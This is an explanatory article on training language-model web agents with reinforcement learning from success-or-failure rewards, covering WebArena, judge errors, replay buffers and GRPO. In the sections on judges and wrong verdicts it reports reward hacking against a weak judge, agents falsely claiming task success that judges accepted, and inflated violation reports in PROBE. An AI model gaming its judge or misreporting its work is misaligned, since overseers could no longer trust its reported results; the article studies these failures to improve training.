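# Reinforcement learning for language-model web agents from success-or-failure rewards: fresh episodes versus replay buffers

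## How a web agent works and what it learns from

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks in a web browser, such as looking up a sales figure, changing an account setting or posting a message. In a language-model web agent, a large language model receives the current page at each step and writes the next action. Ordinary software then performs that action in the browser and returns the resulting page.

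General-purpose language models can do some of this from instructions alone, but developers who want a reliable agent usually train the model further. They can train it to imitate recorded demonstrations or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For web tasks, the score is often just 1 for success and 0 for failure. Some developers train only on attempts the current model has just made, while others store older attempts and train on them repeatedly. Both groups have published strong systems, but they disagree about whether storing old attempts is worthwhile.

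### One task from first page to score

WebArena is a set of tasks on working copies of websites. One of its tasks is to answer "What are the top-3 best-selling products in Jan 2023?" using the administration site of an online shop, where staff manage products, orders and customers. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) print the opening of a successful attempt at this task by an agent they trained with reinforcement learning.

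The agent starts with the task, a list of permitted actions and the text of the first page. WebAgent-R1 reads simplified HTML, a cut-down version of the page's source code in which each element the agent can use has a number. Other agents read the accessibility tree, a more compact outline that lists each element by role and label. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of an accessibility tree for this same task. It shows a menu with links for the dashboard, sales, catalogue, customers and so on, where the link "REPORTS" has the number 1312. The model can select an element by its number instead of pointing to a spot on the screen.

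WebAgent-R1's first response contains a line of reasoning that identifies the "REPORTS" section in the left sidebar, followed by one action, `do(action="Click", element="7")`. The software performs the click, and a menu of reports opens. In its second response, the model identifies "Bestsellers" under the "Products" heading and clicks element 27.

The remaining steps come from a written guide to the task that Gan, He and colleagues (2026) gave to a different model in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. The agent selects "Month" from a dropdown as the report's period, enters 1 January and 31 January 2023 as the start and end dates, and clicks a button to run the report. This takes four more steps at one action per response. The agent then checks that the report has three rows and calls `exit` with a message that names the three products. A checking program compares the message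 with a reference answer and returns the score.

So the whole attempt takes about seven responses and receives a single number. Many different mistakes can result in a 0. For instance, an agent could finish immediately by copying three names from the table of products and quantities on the shop's dashboard, but those figures don't answer a question about January. An agent that did everything correctly until it mistyped the end date could also receive a 0.

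### Policy, history and episode

Reinforcement learning has standard names for these pieces. A *turn* is one exchange, in which the agent sees a page, writes a response and acts. An *episode* is the complete attempt, from the first page until the agent exits or reaches a limit on the number of steps. (Papers also call it a trajectory or a rollout.) Write $s_t$ for the page at turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the action the agent then takes. The *history* at turn $t$ is everything up to and including the current page:

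$$h_t = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t)$$

The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the language model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given the task and the history. Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model writes in small units of text called tokens, so the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. During training, the software samples from these probabilities instead of always taking the most likely action, so two episodes on the same task can differ, and one may succeed where the other fails. The agent receives the *reward* $r \in \{0, 1\}$ once, at the end of the episode.

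The agent works under *partial observability*, meaning it never sees the website's full state. The shop's order records are in a database, and the agent learns about them only through the pages it opens. A single page can run to thousands of tokens, so the model can't keep every earlier page in its context. Wei and colleagues replace each past page in the history with a short placeholder and keep all the past actions. They instruct the model to write a note whenever it reads something it will need later. By the seventh turn of the best-sellers task, the model therefore has only the task, its six earlier responses and the current page.

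Web agents differ in how many actions they can take per turn, which matters when comparing them. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, train an agent that looks at screenshots and can take several browser actions in one turn, such as clicking on a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. WebAgent-R1 permits only one action per turn, so a 20-turn limit allows it considerably fewer actions.

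### Where agents train and where they are tested

Training by trial and error requires websites where mistakes do no harm and that can be reset afterwards. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built such websites for *WebArena*. They reviewed about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, identified the most common kinds of site, and built self-hosted versions from open-source software and real data: an online shop, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, a copy of the code-hosting service GitLab, and the shop administration site from the example above. They also included a map and an English Wikipedia. Scripts restore every site to the same initial state, and the same action in the same state always has the same result, neither of which is guaranteed on live websites.

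WebArena has 812 tasks, generated from 241 templates by filling in blanks such as a product or a date. Some tasks ask for information, while others require the agent to reach a particular page or change something on the site. A few are deliberately impossible, and the correct response is to say so. When WebArena was released, the best agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170, averaging 110 seconds per task.

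Most research on reinforcement learning for text-based web agents uses WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena introduced in *VisualAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They selected 165 tasks as a test set, dropped those that span several websites and repaired conditions that made no sense. Agents train on the other 647 WebArena tasks, which did not go through the same human verification, so some may well reward the wrong thing. Because a template yields 3.3 tasks on average, many test tasks probably have near-duplicates in the training set. A high score on the 165 is good evidence that an agent has mastered these five sites and these kinds of request, but weaker evidence about how it would do on a site it has never visited.

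WebArena-Lite also comes with demonstrations for imitation. Liu and colleagues list 1,186 complete demonstrations with 9,522 steps between them, about eight steps each. Papers, including the one on WebAgent-R1, usually give the misleading figure of 9,460 trajectories, which are almost certainly single turns, each paired with its history, rather than complete episodes. The demonstrations cover tasks separate from the 647. To create them, the researchers wrote 40 task patterns, filled them in with items from the sites, and wrote a program to solve each pattern. They chose programs because human annotators struggled with the unfamiliar interfaces and the prompted models of the time succeeded on fewer than 20% of tasks.

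A second family of tests runs the agent on real websites. The three that recur in this literature are WebVoyager (January 2024), Online-Mind2Web (April 2025) and DeepShop (June 2025), which concentrates on shopping. These tests are closer to what a user would want from an agent, but researchers have much less control over the conditions. Yang and colleagues report problems on live sites with pop-ups, redirects, systems that detect and block bots, pages that change without notice, and network failures. Often no fixed rule can check the result, so another model has to judge it. New scores also become harder to compare with old ones as the sites change, and Yang and colleagues warn that WebVoyager's sites have had the longest time to do so.

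### Imitation and its limit

Training normally begins with *behaviour cloning*, supervised training to imitate the actions in recorded demonstrations. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a collection of $N$ demonstrated turns, each a pair of a history and the action the demonstrator took. The training procedure adjusts $\theta$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{(h_t, a_t) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

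The loss for each demonstrated turn is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action, and the total loss is the average over all turns. If the policy gives the click on "REPORTS" a probability of 0.5, that turn's loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11. Every turn has its own target, so the signal is dense and the training is stable. The formula contains no reward. This stage is hard to skip for a small model because it teaches the format of a valid action, and a model that cannot produce valid actions almost never succeeds.

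The limit of cloning becomes clear when the policy browses on its own. Suppose it picks a suitable action 95% of the time. Expert solutions in WebArena average about ten steps (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *WebRL*), and the policy would get ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time. A wrong choice would matter less if the policy knew how to recover, but the demonstrations mostly contain pages that a competent demonstrator reached. In the best-sellers task, for example, the expert clicks "REPORTS" from the product catalogue. Zhang and colleagues also tried the "Filters" button there, and the site returned a different list of products, with no sales figures. If the demonstrations never include that second page, the cloned policy has no example to follow there, and one error tends to lead to another.

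Demonstrations written by programs make this worse, because a program seldom tries something, fails and backs out. Real agents fail in messy ways. Gan and colleagues reviewed 102 failed attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found agents that scrolled up and down in a loop, answered too early, or left a form half complete.

Demonstrating recoveries as well can help to some extent. Liu and colleagues found that demonstrations containing errors and their corrections clearly helped models in two of their other environments, a simulated household and a web-design task. But someone has to guess in advance which mistakes the agent will make, and those depend on the agent and shift as it learns. Adding the agent's own failures to $\mathcal{D}$ would teach the model to repeat them, because the formula has no way to mark an action as bad. Zhang and colleagues get around part of this without any reward,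 by training the model to predict the page that each of its own actions leads to, or to explain why the expert's choice was better. Reinforcement learning more directly uses the outcome of the agent's own episode to make its actions more or less likely.

### Fresh and stored episodes

Training on the agent's own episodes is *on-policy* when the episodes come from the current version of the policy, or one very close to it. For example, the current model attempts the best-sellers task eight times, the training procedure uses those eight episodes for an update and discards them, and the updated model makes eight new attempts. The definition includes very close versions because developers often make several small updates from one batch of episodes, and after the first update, the batch comes from a slightly older version of the policy.

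Training is *off-policy* when the episodes come from an older version of the policy or from another agent. For example, if last week's model looked for the best-sellers on the dashboard and today's model goes straight to the reports, training today's model on last week's episode is off-policy. Wei and colleagues argue against such data with a hypothetical case. An agent has to log out of an account and later edit the user's profile, which requires logging back in. If its training data come from an earlier version that never logged out, they contain no example of logging back in, and the agent may act as though it still had access. The case is plausible, but it illustrates a gap in what the old episodes cover more than any harm from their age, since older episodes that included a log-out would not have the gap.

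Training procedures that reuse old episodes usually store them in a *replay buffer* and draw batches from it. WebRL, the system of Qi and colleagues, trains in phases and keeps the successful episodes from each phase in its buffer. A success on the best-sellers task in the first phase can therefore be used for training again in the fourth, after the policy has changed several times. Qi and colleagues keep the buffer so that the model does not forget old skills while it learns new tasks, and because successes are scarce.

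That scarcity and the slowness of browsing make it difficult to choose between fresh and stored episodes. One pass through the 647 training tasks, with eight attempts per task and ten turns per attempt, requires almost 52,000 model responses, each with a browser action to carry out. Fresh episodes match the policy being updated, but the agent has to browse to produce every one of them. Reusing stored episodes takes almost no extra work, but they record the choices of an earlier version of the policy.

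## How an episode is judged a success or a failure

Training depends on the score given at the end of each episode, whether the episodes are fresh or stored. On self-hosted sites, a checking program usually assigns this score. On live websites, a second model, called the judge, reads a record of the episode and assigns it. Both methods sometimes give a failed episode a 1, which is a *false positive*, or a successful episode a 0, which is a *false negative*.

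### WebArena's rules

Zhou and colleagues wrote three kinds of check for WebArena. The first, string match, compares the agent's final message with a reference answer. When a task asks which customer has cancelled the most orders, the message must be exactly "Samantha Jones". Other tasks only require the message to contain the reference text. For example, an agent that has to find the name and email address behind a phone number passes if both appear anywhere in its reply. Although these checks are called "rule-based", a language model decides whether the reply means the same as the reference when a correct answer could take many forms, such as a comparison of walking and driving times.

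The second kind, URL match, checks the address of the page where the agent finished. If the task is to bring up the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user, the agent passes if the browser ends on the GitLab address that lists them. The third kind runs a program that inspects the site itself. For example, one task is to post a question on the forum about whether the user needs a car in New York. The program finds the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC".

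A rule that requires an exact match can reject correct answers. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park scored 0 because the rule accepted only the bare name. A looser rule, which checks only whether the reply contains the expected text, can accept wrong answers, such as "100" when the correct answer is "10". *TimeWarp* (2026), a later benchmark for web agents, prevents this by matching whole words only. The looser rule is more common in WebArena, where *Surfer 2* (2025) counts 176 tasks that use it and 45 that require an exact match.

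An agent can pass a URL check after doing only part of the task. The documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a corrected version of the benchmark, describes an agent that was supposed to retrieve some data but only opened the right page, and still passed the original check. Checks on the site's state can also depend on an unstated assumption. *AgentOccam* (2024) describes tasks in which the agent must draft an email to the shop owner through a contact form. To pass, the draft must still be in the form when the check runs, but every capable agent tested there sent the email, which emptied the form, and so scored 0.

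### How often the rules are wrong

Gan and colleagues reviewed the failures of GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite under four settings and found 9 to 14 wrongly failed tasks out of 165 in each, or 15.5% to 24.6% of the model's real successes. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 23 WebArena episodes scored as failures and judged that 5 had succeeded. With so few episodes, the true share of wrongly failed episodes could be from about 10% to 42%. Both groups looked only at failures, so neither could find episodes wrongly scored as successes.

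Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 episodes from four models on five benchmarks as successes or failures. These labels can be used to measure a check's *precision*, the share of accepted episodes that really succeeded, and its *recall*, the share of real successes that it accepted. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports 79.0% precision and 53.8% recall for the rules on WebArena. Together with the four agents' success rates, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 9% and a false-negative rate of about 46%.

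That second figure is far above what Gan and colleagues found, probably in part because they overturned a verdict only when they could document a fault in the check, and because they used WebArena-Lite, whose creators had already repaired some conditions. Expert labels can be disputed too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 episodes that the experts had marked as successes and considered 8 of them failures.

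The rules also underestimate some models more than others. On WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was 55.1% when judged by the experts and 30.8% under the rules, while Qwen2.5-VL's was less than 4 points lower under the rules. If much of this difference comes from how models phrase their answers, as the Maine example suggests, an agent trained against these rules will learn the phrasing they accept, and some of its measured improvement over an untrained model will come from formatting.

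*WebArena Verified* audits all 812 tasks, replaces the substring rule, and clarifies ambiguous instructions. Agents now return a structured answer that states what kind of task they performed, and the checker converts variants such as "Jan" and "January" to one form before comparing. With the one baseline agent tested, false negatives fell by about 11%.

### Judge models

A judge avoids the formatting problem because it can recognise a correct answer in any wording, but it is easier to mislead. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on their labelled episodes, and none reached 70% precision. The judges often accepted the agent's account of what had happened. In one episode, the task was to open the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened one from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of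 cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge described this as a purchase.

Later judges are better. WebJudge, from *An Illusion of Progress?*, extracts the key requirements of the task and then selects the screenshots relevant to them. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, it reached 81.2% precision and 58.0% recall on WebArena, slightly better than the rules on both.

The Universal Verifier, developed by Rosset and colleagues, writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that it can't tailor them to the agent's behaviour. It then finds the screenshots relevant to each criterion and checks the agent's claims against them. On 140 episodes with human labels, its false-positive rate was 1%, compared with 22% for WebJudge and 45% for the WebVoyager benchmark's own judge. On a second set of 106 episodes, the rates were 8%, 40% and 60%. However, the Universal Verifier rejected almost a third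 of the real successes in both sets.

A stronger underlying model doesn't remove this trade-off. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager judge, its false-positive rate on the first set fell from 45% to 10%, but its false-negative rate rose from 24% to 44%. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor measure of a judge's value for training. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports the same problem with judges of research citations, which differed widely in their balance of false positives and false negatives even when their overall scores were similar.

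These errors affect published results as well as training. Microsoft's agent Fara-7B scored 74.6% on WebVoyager with the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% with the Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier is strict, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between, but WebVoyager scores from the official judge are likely to be much too high.

Judges can be highly precise in some settings. *CUA-Universe* (2026) uses a judge to filter training episodes from 16 applications. The judge accepts only episodes that score at least 0.75, which screens out many unfinished ones. Human annotators confirmed 475 of 480 accepted episodes as complete successes, and the other five were partial successes.

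### Three judges for OpenWebRL

Yang and colleagues trained OpenWebRL on live websites, so they needed a judge for every completed episode. By default, they used GPT-4.1, which receives the task, the agent's final answer, three recent screenshots and a text record of the agent's actions and the browser's responses, and returns a verdict of success or failure. Code handles the clear cases first. For instance, an episode that runs out of steps scores 0 without a call to the judge. If the judge times out, the training software can leave the episode out of the update.

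The reward is not strictly binary. An episode that ends because of repeated format errors scores −1, so a model that can't produce valid actions receives a larger penalty than a model that tries the task and fails. An episode scores 1 only if the format is correct and the verdict is favourable.

A typical run needs 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 and costs about $545.50. To avoid this expense, Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 episodes that GPT-4.1 had already judged, teaching it to reproduce both the explanation and the verdict. On 500 held-out episodes, the small judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time, though this figure counts any mistake the two judges share as agreement. On the human-labelled episodes of AgentRewardBench, the small judge had 72.8% precision and 72.5% recall. Yang and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because those episodes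 come from different agent software and lack most of the browser feedback the judge learned to use.

The agent trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge averaged 68.4% across three live benchmarks, almost the same as the 68.3% for the agent trained with the small judge. But the small judge's agent scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop, a difference of seven tasks on DeepShop.

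A third run used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, a general-purpose model of similar size with no extra training for judging. The agent earned higher training rewards than under the other judges, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web was substantially lower. This is *reward hacking*, in which the policy learns to raise its score without getting better at the task. GPT-4.1 judged success in this comparison, so the measure of real success is imperfect. Still, an agent that does well only with the weaker judge has very probably learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. The small judge trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts didn't have this problem, so a judge doesn't have to be large to be usable.

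### What wrong verdicts do to training

False positives do the most damage when real successes are rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its episodes, and the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates are both 10%. Out of 1,000 episodes, 100 succeed and the judge accepts 90 of them. The other 900 fail, and the judge accepts 90 of those too. Half of the 180 accepted episodes are therefore failures, even though the judge is right 90% of the time.

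In general, let $p$ be the true success rate, $f$ the false-positive rate and $m$ the false-negative rate. The share of accepted episodes that are really failures is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + (1-m)p}$$

The table applies this formula to the WebArena rates calculated above from Lù and colleagues' labels, and to the rates Rosset and colleagues measured on their first set of episodes. The measured rates are rough. For example, the Universal Verifier's 1% probably represents a single episode.

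| Source of the verdict | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | False "successes" when the agent succeeds 10% of the time | False "successes" when it succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| WebArena's rules | 9% | 46% | 60% | 14% |
| WebVoyager judge (GPT-4o) | 45% | 24% | 84% | 37% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% | 33% | 75% | 25% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 12% | 1% |

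The last two columns matter for a buffer of successes because a false success that enters the buffer stays there, and training can draw on it repeatedly. The earliest entries are also the least reliable, because the agent collected them when it seldom succeeded. In the worked example, half of the episodes stored at a 10% success rate are false, compared with a tenth of those stored at 50%. WebRL's buffer is exposed to this problem because it relies on a trained judge. Even so, a buffer in which half the episodes are real successes is a better source of examples than the agent's episodes as a whole, of which only a tenth succeed. Developers can also rescore stored episodes when they have a better judge. ServiceNow's checker makes this easy for WebArena because it works from a saved log of network traffic and doesn't need the website running.

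On-policy training discards each batch after an update or a few, so a single false success has little influence. If the judge's mistakes are random, the average score is

$$f + (1 - f - m)\,p$$

which in the worked example is $0.1 + 0.8p$. The score still rises whenever the true success rate rises, so training pushes in the right direction with a signal that is 20% weaker. The signal disappears only when $f + m$ reaches 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models noisy rewards with the same two error rates, warns that verdicts from AI models can be systematically biased as well as noisy, and the formula doesn't cover that case.

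Systematic mistakes are the greater danger for on-policy training. If the judge tends to accept an agent's confident claims of success, episodes with such claims score higher, the update makes them more common, and the next batch contains more of them. *PROBE* (2026) reports a measured case of this kind from outside web browsing, in which reinforcement learning trained a model to get other agents to violate rules, and a judge supplied part of the reward. For one rule, the violations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302 over training, but a deterministic check confirmed none of them. A replay buffer offers only partial protection, because it also fills with misleading episodes if the policy supplying them has drifted.

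A judge's error rates can also change while the judge stays the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares 14 model-based judges on the AgentRewardBench episodes. They accepted an average of 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved, though part of the difference comes from the mix of tasks. If the same holds during training, judges are least reliable on the tasks within an agent's reach, where it has the most to learn.

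Developers have several ways to make a judge harder to fool. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes ZeroGUI, which queries the judge several times and accepts an episode only if every verdict is favourable. This removes mistakes that vary between queries, but not those the judge makes every time. *CLIFT* (2026) converts a judge's feedback into a bank of weighted questions about the state of the page, and lowers the weight of any question that stops being informative. Developers can inspect the questions behind a suspicious score.

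## From one success signal to an update for every action

Once a check or a judge has scored an episode, the training software has to turn that one number into a change in the model's weights. It can't differentiate the score directly, because the outcome depends on a browser, a web server and a database whose inner workings aren't available to it. The *policy gradient*, a formula for raising the success rate, avoids this problem by using only the episodes, their scores and the policy's probabilities.

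### The policy gradient

Write $\tau$ for an episode and $r(\tau)$ for its reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward, which for a reward of 0 or 1 is simply the success rate. It is a sum over every episode that could happen, each weighted by its probability under the current policy:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, r(\tau)$$

The probability of an episode of $T$ turns is the product of the probabilities of its pages and actions:

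$$P_\theta(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

The factors $P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$ describe how the website responds, and their values are unknown. The next step is to take the gradient $\nabla_\theta$, the direction in which to move the weights to increase a quantity fastest. Because the derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, the gradient of $P_\theta(\tau)$ equals $P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)$, so

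$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, r(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the website's terms in that sum don't contain $\theta$. Their gradient is zero, so they drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\, r(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right]$$

The software can estimate this average by letting the policy attempt some tasks. For each episode, it adds up the gradients of the log probabilities of the actions, multiplies the sum by the reward, and moves the weights in the resulting direction. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

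The average is over episodes from the current policy, which is the theoretical reason for preferring fresh episodes. An older policy produces the same episodes with different frequencies, so the formula needs a correction when applied to that policy's episodes.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, failed episodes contribute nothing to the gradient. Each successful episode contributes the same gradient as behaviour cloning on its actions, apart from a constant factor, so the agent learns to imitate its own successes.

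### Leaving the page text out

The model reads an episode as a sequence of tokens in which page text alternates with its own responses. The policy gradient has terms only for the responses, so the software masks the page text by leaving those tokens out of the loss. The model still reads them as input. Without the mask, a successful episode would also train the model to predict the HTML of the shop's product catalogue.

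Without the mask, page text would also dominate the update because it is much longer than the responses. Wei and colleagues measured average response lengths of 142 tokens for Qwen2.5-3B and 39 for Llama-3.1-8B before training them. They also update the mask whenever a placeholder replaces an old page.

### Subtracting a baseline

The plain formula never pushes probabilities down, and its estimates are noisy. Subtracting a fixed number $b$, called a *baseline*, from every reward helps with both. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the amount it removes is

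$$b\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau) = b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible episodes add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their total has no gradient.

Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 90% of the time. Without a baseline, the update pushes up every action in nine out of ten episodes, including the bad ones. With a baseline of 0.9, successes have a weight of 0.1 and failures a weight of −0.9, so each failure counts nine times as much as each success. If the size of an episode's gradient depends little on its outcome, a baseline equal to the success rate $p$ multiplies the variance by about $1-p$. This reduces the variance by about 90% for this agent, but by only about 10% for one that succeeds 10% of the time.

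A baseline can depend on the task and on everything the agent has seen so far, but not on the action it is about to take. The reward minus the baseline estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than expected.

### GRPO over many turns

One way to get a baseline is to train a second model, the *critic*, to predict the reward. The widely used algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) does this. *TSR* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, makes the usual objection that learning a critic can be resource-intensive and unstable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems, has no critic. The policy attempts the same task $G$ times, and the group's average reward is the baseline.

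Wei and colleagues adapted GRPO to web agents and called the result M-GRPO, for multi-turn GRPO. In the notation used here, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t\frac{1}{|a_{i,t}|}\sum_k\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t,k}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t,k},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big]$$

where $i$ counts the episodes in the group, $t$ the turns in an episode and $k$ the tokens in a response. Episode $i$ has $T_i$ turns, and its response at turn $t$ has $|a_{i,t}|$ tokens. The minus sign is there because the software minimises the loss.

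$A_i$ is the *group advantage*, which compares the episode's reward with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

The advantage has no index for the turn or the token, so it is the same for every token the agent wrote in an episode. The mean includes the episode's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline mustn't depend on the agent's actions. The effect is small because, before the division by the standard deviation, including that reward only multiplies the average gradient by $(G-1)/G$ and doesn't change its direction.

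The *importance ratio* $\rho_{i,t,k}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. For the first update from a new batch, the two policies are the same, so every ratio is 1. The gradient is then the policy gradient with $A_i$ in place of the reward, apart from the averaging.

Later updates from the same batch move the ratio away from 1, and the clip limits how far they can push it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value Wei and colleagues use, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by a fifth, say from 0.50 to 0.60, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its probability has fallen by a fifth. The minimum keeps the clip from blocking corrections, so if an update has lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage, later updates can still raise it. The ratio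 can be much further from 1 for stored episodes, because the policy that produced them may be very different from the current one.

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference policy, usually the cloned model that reinforcement learning started from. Wei and colleagues give it a very small weight, $\beta = 0.001$, and Yang and colleagues leave it out of OpenWebRL.

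The three fractions average over the tokens in a response, the turns in an episode and the episodes in the group. A response therefore counts the same whether it has 40 tokens or 400, and an episode counts the same whether it has 5 turns or 20.

### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose the agent attempts the best-sellers task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75} = 0.433$. The advantages are

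$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433} = +1.73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} = -0.58$$

Every token in the two successful episodes has an advantage of +1.73, whether it belongs to the click on "REPORTS", the start date or the final answer, and every token in the six failed episodes has −0.58.

Rarer successes get larger advantages. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. The advantages are the same if all eight attempts fail and the judge wrongly accepts one. That mistake affects only one batch, but the accepted attempt gets the largest positive advantage possible in a group of eight.

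Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each task counts. A group with one success in eight has 66% of the total weight of an evenly split group, compared with 44% without the division. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, suspected that this extra weight on very easy and very hard tasks could make training unstable. They tested their own algorithm both ways on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. With the division, the success rate was 65.0% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 72.8% for one with 7 billion. Without it, the rates were 67.4% and 75.2%. The results varied by 3 to 5 points between runs, so this is only weak evidence against dividing.

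### Groups with no signal

If all the episodes in a group succeed, or all of them fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The agent has browsed through $G$ episodes and, apart from any KL penalty, the update ignores them. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a useful group is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The table gives this chance for three group sizes. Yang and colleagues use 5, Feng and colleagues use 8, and *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 for GRPO.

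| Success rate on the task | Groups of 5 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| 6% | 27% | 39% | 63% |
| 20% | 67% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 41% | 57% | 81% |

A larger group is more likely to be useful but takes more browsing. At a success rate of 6%, 80 episodes give about four useful groups if each group has 5 episodes, or about three if each has 16.

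The formula may partly explain why behaviour cloning matters so much for WebAgent-R1. Wei and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the cloned Qwen2.5-3B's success rate on test tasks from 20.0% to 33.9%, but slightly lowered the original model's rate from 6.1%. They suggest that the original model rarely earned a reward because it often wrote incomplete or badly formed actions.

With groups of 8, though, the formula gives 39% useful groups at a 6% success rate, which ought to be enough to learn something. The true share was probably lower, because the formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard, and any variation in difficulty reduces the share. At the extreme, an agent that always solves 6% of the tasks and never solves the others produces no useful groups.

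Yang and colleagues discard groups in which every reward is the same and keep collecting until they have enough useful ones. Their penalty of −1 for repeated format errors also lets some groups without a success produce a signal. If four of five attempts fail without the penalty and the fifth receives it, the advantages are +0.5 for each of the four and −2 for the fifth. The update then makes the actions in four failed episodes more likely. This helps a model that is still learning to write valid actions, but it doesn't teach the model the task.

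### Good actions in failed episodes

In one of the six failed attempts at the best-sellers task, the agent might have done everything right until it mistyped the end date. Its correct click on "REPORTS" would still get the same advantage as the typo, −0.58. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome is the *credit assignment* problem.

The errors average out over enough episodes. Suppose the agent clicks "REPORTS" in half of its attempts, and succeeds in 40% of those and 10% of the rest. Its overall success rate is then 25%, as in the example. The average advantage of the click is $0.4\times1.73 - 0.6\times0.58$, or about +0.35, while the average for the alternatives is about −0.35. Training therefore favours the right click in the long run, but it needs extra episodes because 60% of the clicks on "REPORTS" get a push in the wrong direction.

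The uniform advantage may also make training less stable. Li and colleagues found that GRPO collapsed on WebShop when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning before each action. Removing the division by the standard deviation or dropping the KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and using more tasks with fewer attempts at each only delayed it. They blame the uniform advantage and noise in the group averages. That explanation is plausible, but they reached it mostly by ruling out other causes, and GRPO was stable on WebShop when the same model didn't reason at length.

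### Comparing actions taken on the same page

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same pages, and Feng and colleagues use this overlap to assign credit more precisely. Their algorithm, GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), collects every turn in the group that the agent took from a given page and compares what happened next. It gives each turn a discounted return $\gamma^{T-t}r$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so actions closer to a success get more credit. An action's step advantage is its return minus the average return for that page, optionally divided by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds this to the ordinary group advantage.

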